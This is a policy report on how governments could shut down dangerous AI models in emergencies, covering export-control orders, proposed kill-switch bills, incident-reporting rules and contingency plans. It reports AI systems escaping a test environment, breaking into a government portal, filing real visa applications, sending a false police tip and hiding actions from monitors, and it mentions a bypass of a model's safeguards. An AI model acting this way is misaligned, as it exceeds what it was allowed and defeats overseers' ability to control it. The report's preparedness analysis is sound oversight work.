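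Commitments that were actually written in advance are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. In 2024, Anthropic decided that the self-copying abilities in its first policy didn't call for stricter safeguards after all. It may have learned something that justified the change, or it may have just relaxed its threshold. But the company did apply stricter safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI did declare that Astra had met its Critical threshold.

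Governments could make the retroactive argument much stronger by removing its reliance on hindsight. They could publish a dated list now of events that would alarm them if they happened in the next two years, each described precisely enough that two independent evaluators would agree on whether it had happened. They would then have to explain publicly any decision to ignore or remove an item.

### Features of the triggers that worked

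| Trigger | Was the response ready? | Did the trigger come before most of the harm? | Could those who would bear the cost change the rule? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh flood aid | Yes | Yes | No | Aid arrived in time to help |
| US bank rules | Yes | No | No | Regulators acted, but after the losses |
| US deficit targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Congress raised the targets, then replaced them |
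| China's circuit breaker | Yes | No | No | Trading stopped, and the regulator dropped the rule |
| WHO declaration | In few countries | Yes | Yes | Many states waited |
| Anthropic's pause | Only partly | Yes | Yes | The company dropped it |

Only the flood aid had all three features, and it was the only clear success. The bank rules and the circuit breaker show that having a response ready was not enough. Six cases are too few to prove much, though, and readers could dispute several of the entries.

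Control over the rule seems to matter most when the response is expensive. No parliament can stop a later one from repealing a law, so a government can't fully copy the law against houses on the flood plain. But it can make it harder to back out by having the response begin unless someone acts to stop it. UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 under a rule of this kind. Congress could also cancel Gramm–Rudman's cuts, but only by publicly passing a law, which took almost five years.

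A government can tell before an emergency whether developers expect it to act when its trigger is met. If they do, they should start building the required safeguards, or lobbying hard against the rule, well before a model comes near the threshold. If they do neither, they probably expect the government to back down.

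## What powers do governments have to stop a dangerous AI system in an emergency?

The US government can take an American AI model offline within hours, as it did on 12 June 2026. It used an export law because no American law in force is about stopping dangerous AI models. Britain has broad emergency powers, but most of the models it might want to stop run abroad. The European Union has a power written for AI but no fast procedure for using it. None of the three can recall a model after its developer has published the weights.

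### The powers in force

| Power | Who acts | On what finding | How fast | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | President | An unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | Same day | One year, renewable without limit |
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | President | National defence requires it | Days | No fixed limit |
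| Export controls (US, 2018 law) | Commerce Department | An unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence gets the item, or a technology essential to national security | On receipt of a letter | Until the department lifts them |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if there is no time | An emergency threatens serious damage, and existing law is not enough | Same day | 30 days, or less if Parliament does not approve |
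| AI Act, Article 93 (EU, 2024) | European Commission | Restriction or withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | No deadline | No fixed limit |

The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the first of these laws did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. The law does let the president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency. This would work for a foreign model or a foreign buyer of an American one, but it fits badly if an American company loses control of its own model at home. Congress has also barred presidents from using the law against "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that AI models and their answers might qualify.

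Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to get companies to supply the military. The president can make companies fill government orders first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. President Biden used the Act to require developers to report on their largest training runs. A president might try to stop a run by reassigning its computers to defence work, but that interpretation of the Act is untested, and the Act is much better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop.

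Britain's Act is the broadest of the five. Ministers can make almost any rule they consider appropriate, including bans and confiscation, if an emergency has happened or is about to happen. An attack that cut off electricity, money or communications would clearly qualify as an emergency. The rules lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Ministers did not use these powers even in the COVID-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new Act.

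These powers would have been little use to a British minister worried about Astra, OpenAI's model with Critical hacking abilities. She could have ordered British companies not to use it, but it was unreleased and held by an American company. In September the British government rejected calls for an AI "kill switch". *You're still going to be steamrolled* (Hale, 2026) quotes the argument that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway.

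Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article does not strictly require the Commission to evaluate a model before a withdrawal, but the Commission would want an evaluation to defend its decision in court. The power applies to models on the EU market, so it would not stop a training run in Texas.

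### The letter to Anthropic

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of its most capable model. Anthropic had released Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, to the public three days earlier. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, confirms that Lutnick required a licence to export either model or to transfer it to a foreign national inside the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

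The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick could act this quickly because he used an "is informed" letter, which doesn't require the usual draft rule and public comments. In such a letter, the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies at once. The department had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

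Nobody had used one to control access to an AI model, and the legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions, one allowing interim controls on emerging technologies and the other covering goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously supports a ban on every foreigner. Three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had also treated remote use of software as not an export, and Fable's users receive answers from the model without receiving the model itself.

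Foreign companies do copy American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, and the government could cite this in its defence. But export rules have not treated the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a transfer of it. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes how Anthropic chose to work with the government instead of suing.

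The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, claimed the workaround made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Over 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end.

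On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. He reserved the right in the letter to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

This was far faster than any law described so far, and stricter than anything the government did publicly after the break-ins that came to light from July on. But IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, from an association of privacy professionals, argues that the ban probably covered foreigners because export control was the only tool available immediately. An official worried about a weakness in Fable's safeguards would have had no safety reason to let Americans keep using it while barring the foreign engineers who might fix it.

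### The proposals of 2026

By December there were at least seven proposals for stopping AI models by law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, one from each party, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also covers audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Jacobs's office, 2026) announces the SAFE AI Act, whose text has not yet been released.

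Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to stop some AI development outright. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contains the state's recommendations.

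| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Measure | Court review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has occurred: a model resists shutdown, hides something from monitors, escapes control, or unintentionally causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security Secretary | Any proportionate step, up to shutdown | Appeals court, if the company files within 60 days | Introduced in the House |
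| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Commerce Secretary | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft | The government judges a model unsafe | Federal government (details under discussion) | Block release | Company can challenge the decision in federal court | Under negotiation |
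| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government | Stop dangerous models | Promises due process | Outline only |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A court, at the government's request | Block the model | Comes before the order | Circulated in Congress |
| Sanders–Casar bill | None, since the measures apply by law | Congress | Ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development | Ordinary challenges to a law | Introduced |
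| California's plan | An emergency | The state | Immediate shutdown, and a cap on AI that designs its own successors | Not yet defined | Recommendations |

California's plan would let the state order an immediate shutdown of an AI model in an emergency. Companies would have to prepare verified ways to contain a model and shut it down. The state would set minimum standards, and independent experts would test models during training, development and use. The state could also cap **recursive self-improvement**, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. No other proposal in the table gives officials a power aimed specifically at that process. The state would first have to define and measure it, which could be difficult because AI already does much of the ordinary work of building new models. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have a large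 say in what happens to the plan.

The FRONTIER Act is the most carefully worked out proposal. The Commerce Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger left no time. That order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after examining the facts again. The company could demand a hearing within ten days of the provisional order, see the evidence, and make the Secretary justify the decision. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and individuals could go to prison.

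Two events from 2026 show how differently these bills would work in practice. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act only after an incident, and it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, so OpenAI might have argued that the law did not apply to the case its sponsors cited. The government could have replied that the test ended when the models got out. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have received a report within 72 hours. But they could have stopped the models only if they found an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, which would have been hard after a break-in that killed nobody.

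The weakness in Fable's safeguards would probably not have triggered the AI Kill Switch Act, because a person had got around the safeguards and nobody had suffered serious harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have acted if he believed that Fable offered new help in making a cyberweapon that could cause over $1 billion in damage. He would have had to give Anthropic his evidence, which the company received only orally in June.

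The FRONTIER Act is also meant to be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent some improvised orders, but probably not all. Lutnick justified the June letter by the risk that foreign spies would use the models, and a later Secretary could cite the same grounds.

### What a shutdown order can reach

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can stop it with little technical difficulty, as Anthropic did within hours of receiving the letter. If cloud companies also sell access to the model, the order has to bind them too. The FRONTIER Act does this by covering anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer break it.

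Governments could also stop training runs, because the largest ones need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Developers regularly save partly trained models, so they could usually resume a run if the order to stop it proved mistaken, though they would lose time and pay for idle chips. If the data centre were abroad, the US government could order an American company to stop the run, but would need the host government's help if the company refused.

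The law may not always allow such an order. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to technology that a company offers to others, and the steps it lists, such as cutting off users, are mostly meant for models in use. It may therefore not cover a model that is still in training or that only the developer's staff use. This gap is serious because an AI system could escape control before release. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and internal use. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers, so a developer couldn't evade an order by making small changes and choosing a new name.

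A government order can do little once a model's weights are published. People who have downloaded the model can run it on their own machines, in any country, without the developer's knowledge. Governments could press websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. This would slow casual users, since the largest models need several expensive chips, but it would hardly stop a hostile state or a well-funded criminal group. Stolen weights present the same problem, as would a model that had copied itself onto computers its developer did not control.

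The term "kill switch" is misleading. Wintermeier's *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way to think* argues that the metaphor hides how AI models work and how they get out of control. Even a perfect shutdown of one hosted model would mainly delay the danger. If rival models are only about 90 days behind, as some estimates suggest for Chinese models, a developer that the government cannot command may soon offer the same ability.

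### What users would lose

Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Users lost access on a Friday evening with no transition period. But Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. The June 2026 case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government shut down all of one company's models at once, or a single model that banks, hospitals and software companies had built into their daily work for a year.

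Even so, the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA argues that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems, although the government meant it to stop attackers. Axios reports that allied governments also lost some of their ability to protect their networks. This problem is specific to models with strong hacking skills, which defenders use to find flaws before attackers do. Shutting down such a model during a wave of attacks could make the damage worse if the attackers were using a different one.

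The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act seem aware of this. They would have regulators consider the danger to critical infrastructure and plan for partial measures, such as moving a service to an earlier version of the model. But a company that receives an order would only have to notify its users as far as practicable. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that businesses that need their software to keep running are worried about the bill.

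Foreign customers also worry because they have no vote in the country that controls the switch. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that by July, the US Secretary of State had asked diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch". Frequent use of the power would gradually weaken it if allies responded by moving to open-weight models, which no government can turn off.

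### How high should the bar be?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The sharpest disagreement is over when it would be justified.

Anthropic's draft has drawn the most criticism for setting too high a threshold for government action. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics accuse it of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. This is a little unfair, because the government would have to show only a risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and would not have to wait for them to happen. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same numbers.

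The word "imminent" is a bigger problem than the number of deaths. If a model has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, the rule that acting is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/*L* justifies a shutdown that costs less than $2 billion. But a judge might well refuse to call a 2% chance imminent. And if an AI system were hiding its intentions, officials might have no evidence that the danger was imminent until it was too late to stop the system. Requiring a court's permission first adds some delay, but in June it would have given Anthropic a chance to dispute the evidence.

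The AI Kill Switch Act would make the government wait too long, since it could act only after an incident, but the bill also defines incidents too broadly. If a model hid any action from a monitoring system, that would count as an incident even if it did no harm. Tests suggest that current models sometimes do this, so a Homeland Security Secretary could probably find grounds to act against most large developers. The bill requires any action to be proportionate, but the Secretary would initially decide what is proportionate.

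The case against a low bar rests mainly on what happened in June. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, points out that all software has flaws that need repair, and asks whether the government may now stop an American AI company every time somebody reports one. Anthropic similarly objected that the same standard would halt nearly all new models. Both have a point, because no developer can fully prevent people from getting around its safeguards.

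There are also reasons to suspect political motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

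The evidence is mixed. OpenAI also had to submit a model to government reviews that month, and it complained that they were unsustainable. Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, which he probably wouldn't have done if he were pursuing a vendetta. But because he never published his reasons or his standard, outsiders can't tell whether he made an honest mistake, punished a critic or prevented a real attack. This lack of explanation may be the best argument for a statute. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

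A clear trigger would also help officials who have good reason to act. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026) finds that the November proposals do not make clear what evidence would justify a shutdown. An official who has to argue during an emergency about what "serious and immediate danger" means may hesitate as long as one who has no power to act.

### Emergencies that never ended

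American presidents have a long record of keeping emergency powers that are supposed to be temporary. In 1973 a Senate committee reported that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency since March 1933. Four emergency declarations were in force at the time, and they activated about 470 provisions of law.

Congress responded in 1976 by passing a law that ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents came to renew emergencies routinely. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and his successors renewed it for more than 45 years. The law also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored this requirement for decades. When Congress voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution. Congress ended the COVID-19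 emergency in 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution.

Emergency powers can also outlast the state of emergency itself, as they did in France. The government declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. Before it ended nearly two years later, parliament wrote several of the powers into ordinary law, including house searches and restrictions on people's movements.

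An expiry date does little to limit an emergency power if the official who holds the power can also renew it. The FRONTIER Act partly has this weakness, because the Commerce Secretary could keep renewing an order every 90 days, although he would need new findings each time and a court could overturn them. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date at all. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is stricter, since ministers need Parliament's approval almost immediately and must make new rules after 30 days. But a governing party with a large majority could probably keep getting that approval for as long as it wanted.

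Older American emergencies are an imperfect comparison, because most of the long-running ones support sanctions on foreigners, who have little influence in Washington. A large AI company has customers, investors and lobbyists who would press for an order to end, and in June they succeeded quickly. A permanent shutdown may therefore be less likely than a permanent threat of one. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases for its models. A company that knows a minister can switch off its main product by letter has a strong reason to agree to such requests, whether or not the law requires them. If it agrees, the government doesn't need to issue an order, and there is no order for a court to review.

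## What should a government's contingency plan for an AI emergency contain?

A contingency plan should name who takes each decision, from the first report of an AI incident to the announcement that it is over, and those people should practise the plan together. China has gone furthest in adding AI to its national emergency system. The United States has parts of a plan, while Britain and Australia rely mostly on arrangements they made for other emergencies.

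Even the first step, alerting the government, can go wrong. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had got into an Australian government statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox.

### What the main proposals add

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could handle three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes its developer's control, a foreign group steals a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, some employees see the danger coming but don't know which official to call. Much of the paper's advice is therefore about getting information to the government, through a hotline with staff who would recognise an AI emergency, regular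 interviews with developers' employees, and government inspectors inside the companies. The paper also proposes a permanent emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president's security advisers.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, focuses on when an incident becomes an emergency. It found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a shared definition and criteria, and that developers train staff to escalate warnings.

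Chinese law already divides an emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) suggest measures for each phase. They mainly recommend that China require developers to have if-then commitments, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Their proposal is therefore strongest on the period before anything goes wrong. For the emergency itself, they suggest that companies arrange for outside experts in advance and that cloud companies cut off the computers a runaway model needs.

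The fourth proposal, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), covers what to do after control is lost. It grades emergencies by how much infrastructure a government might have to switch off, and is unusually clear about when to switch it back on.

A short plan that draws on all four might look like the one below. The roles and the time limit are only suggestions.

| Step | Who does it | What must exist beforehand |
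|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | A duty officer, day and night | One telephone number that developers and their employees know |
| Assess it | A few technical experts on call, within six hours | Security clearances and a written scale of severity |
| Declare an emergency | A senior official at the lower levels, a minister at the highest | Named deputies for both |
| Contact the developer and data centres | The duty officer | Direct numbers, which someone checks every few months |
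| Give orders | Whoever has the legal power | Draft orders, and a list of services that depend on each major model |
| Inform the public | One spokesperson | A channel that people can check is genuine |
| End the emergency | An official who did not run the response | A test for lifting each measure |

### Reporting deadlines

A government can find out about an incident from the developer, an employee, a victim or its own monitoring. Most lawmakers have focused on the developer.

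| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | What the developer must report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | A critical safety incident | In force |
| California SB 53, urgent cases | 24 hours | When the developer discovers the danger | An imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident | Essentially the same incidents as in California | From January 2027 |
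| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | In force |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, longer for other harms | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved | A serious incident | Voluntary |

California may go further. In November, its governor recommended expanding incident reporting, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

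Even with a reporting deadline, late detection can cause most of the delay in reporting an incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have shortened the delay of more than two months by days at most.

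Often an incident would not trigger the reporting deadline. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, but it's unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The Act's definition of a reportable incident covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The Commission says the definition also covers cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

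American officials have written a broader definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October advice from NIST, NSA and CISA on handling incidents, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The advice also covers near misses. It is voluntary, but a legislature could borrow the wording.

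A broader duty would produce more reports, many of them trivial, so the agency would need enough staff to sort them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, identifies how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

Companies also have a reason to say little, because a candid report shows investigators what failed and when engineers knew, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want the same facts. To reduce this problem, the EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A government could also accept a short first alert and ask for the analysis later. OpenAI has apologised to Australia for sharing nothing until it had finished its internal investigation.

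### Assessing the report and declaring an emergency

The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) explains why handing every AI incident to the cybersecurity team can fail. Australia's crisis framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these, but the cybersecurity minister might still end up leading the response with the wrong experts.

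An AI incident can happen without any hacking. In a harmless case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The State Department said its systems were never compromised. The break-in at the Australian portal, by contrast, looks much like an ordinary cyber incident. A plan therefore needs a rule for choosing who leads the response, and cyber specialists should be on the assessment team in either case.

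The team then has to say how bad the incident is. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes:

- **Class 0:** the response needs to disrupt no more than a single data centre.
- **Class 1:** the government restricts critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network.
- **Class 2:** it shuts down infrastructure such as power and production across wide areas and accepts catastrophic side effects, because the alternative is worse.

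Each step up needs approval from a higher level of government, which seems right. But the classes describe the response an incident deserves, so an official has to know how severe the incident is before choosing one, and they don't include the threshold that Somani and colleagues found missing. A usable scale would be based on what the team can observe in the first few hours, such as whether the model is still running, whether it has reached computers its developer doesn't control, and whether an essential service has stopped.

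Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from cases where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the trading halts on American stock exchanges. Against a hostile system, officials would escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had checked that the threat was gone. The distinction is sensible if officials know which kind of case they face, but early in an emergency they often won't, and the framework doesn't cover detection or verification. For the lower levels, a reasonable compromise would be a breaker that trips automatically but resets only after a person has checked the system, although this would make false alarms last longer.

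### Contacting companies, giving orders and informing the public

Most of the people a government would need in an AI emergency work outside government. The Strategist says that AI developers, data centre operators and AI safety experts are mostly unfamiliar with Australia's emergency system, and argues that they shouldn't meet its coordinators for the first time in a crisis. Data centre operators belong on the contact list because the developer may be abroad, refuse to help, or no longer control the computers involved.

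The people on the contact list also need to be reachable when ordinary communications fail. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI executives expect the first large disaster to be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Emergency planners usually keep satellite phones or radios for such outages. The AI companies and data centres would need them too.

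Emergency orders can range from restricting who may use a model to rolling back a service or isolating the affected systems. The law determines whether a minister may give such orders, but the plan should state who must approve each one and what else would stop working as a result. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will hesitate less to order a drastic shutdown if hospitals and food suppliers can cope with it. AI planning should therefore include backup supplies, which would also be useful in other disasters.

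Public statements are difficult in an AI emergency because AI can also produce false ones. The Alan Turing Institute's security centre has warned that people use AI tools to spread disinformation and incite violence after terror attacks and similar crises (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). A fake order to switch off a hospital's software during an AI emergency could do real damage. Officials should agree with companies in advance how to verify an order, and tell the public where genuine announcements will appear. They may sometimes have good reason to withhold details, as the NSA did over encryption, but the plan should specify who can decide to withhold them and for how long.

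### Ending the emergency

An AI system can still be dangerous after it has been brought under control. If a model has hidden copies of itself, it could start again when the government reconnects the network. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to remove the threat before relaxing any containment measures. Similarly, the American advice to developers is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent.

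Taken strictly, this could prolong an emergency indefinitely, because nobody can prove that no copy of the model survives anywhere. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the surest method is to leave some restrictions in place permanently. Governments have often kept powers that were meant to be temporary, so a plan should not require complete certainty. It could set a separate test for lifting each restriction, so that hospitals might get a service back after two days while the suspect model stayed off for months.

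Zhang and colleagues recommend following an emergency with an investigation that looks for causes without assigning blame, because people close to an accident are then more likely to be honest. Victims will also want to know who was responsible, and a separate inquiry can address that.

### What governments have now

China's emergency response system covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security, with four levels of severity (Gong 2025, *China's 4-tier emergency response system*). The national plan of February 2025 applies to unexpected events that "cause or may cause" serious social harm (Chinascope translation), so officials needn't wait for the harm to happen. The plan lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need monitoring and prevention.

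Guidelines from a national standards committee, finalized in September 2025, give more detail. They sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describe what to do in each phase. As of February 2026, China was the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, according to The Strategist. That comparison with other countries is fair, but the guidelines are mostly instructions to companies. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped because its existing rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

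China had a small test in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might delete important emails or data if it misunderstood an instruction. Regulators were evidently able to limit a risky product, but restricting a tool that people choose to install is much easier than stopping a model that has escaped.

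In the **United States**, Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, although no federal law clearly requires it. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a system for companies to report incidents. That system would fill in the first row of the plan above. The second row, assessment, may be harder to fill in because it needs experts. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government is losing expertise it needs to rebuild.

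**Britain** has mostly studied the problem. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- or long-term challenge (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The science department has a separate register that includes loss of control. When asked the following week how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control, another minister, Narayan, described research at the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million in funding for alignment projects, but mentioned no coordinating body or plan (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

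Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises additions proposed by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, including compulsory incident reports and a published AI security strategy modelled on the one for biological threats. In July the government put AI at the centre of a new resilience paper but promised a cyber plan as the follow-up, according to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026).

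**Australia** decided in December 2025 to handle AI incidents through its existing crisis framework. The Strategist proposes adding AI as a separate category with its own plan. A government can reasonably choose not to write a new plan for every technology, since many of the same people would respond anyway. But the existing framework still needs AI contacts, and OpenAI's email to a public inbox suggests that the company either didn't have the right contact or didn't use it.

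### What exercises can show

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal tabletop exercise on AI in June 2024. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined emergency without touching real systems. More than 50 experts from governments and companies spent four hours on a cyber incident involving an AI system. In January 2025, after a second exercise, CISA published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. The guide mainly covers attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, so it is of limited help when the attacker is itself an AI agent.

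RAND's Robot Insurgency game came closer to simulating a loss of control. Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a series of cyberattacks. At first they couldn't tell who or what was behind the attacks, though their choices depended heavily on this. That is a problem for any plan whose first step is to determine whether an AI system is hostile.

Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also privately worked through what would happen after a catastrophe, including a public revolt against the industry. They assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI, and their preparations focus mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI says its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it doesn't treat as inevitable. If Curi is right about the focus, companies may have draft laws ready in a real emergency before the government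 has worked out whom to contact at each company.

Exercises are good at exposing faults in procedure. Two agencies may each believe they are in charge, or the only person who can approve an order may be unreachable. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cybersecurity, argues that realistic exercises reveal blind spots that checklists and written plans miss. But an exercise can't show how likely an emergency is or whether a shutdown would stop a real model, because the organisers choose what the imaginary AI system can do. The players also don't face the angry customers or billions of dollars in losses that a real shutdown could cause.

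A government also has to fix the faults that a rehearsal reveals. In October 2016 more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government had not finished acting on most of the report's 22 recommendations. A government that rehearses an AI emergency should publish the faults it finds, as far as security allows, with a date and a responsible official for each. It can start with a simple test, such as having someone ring the duty officer late on a Sunday night to report an imaginary incident.

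## How should governments respond when a warning is ambiguous?

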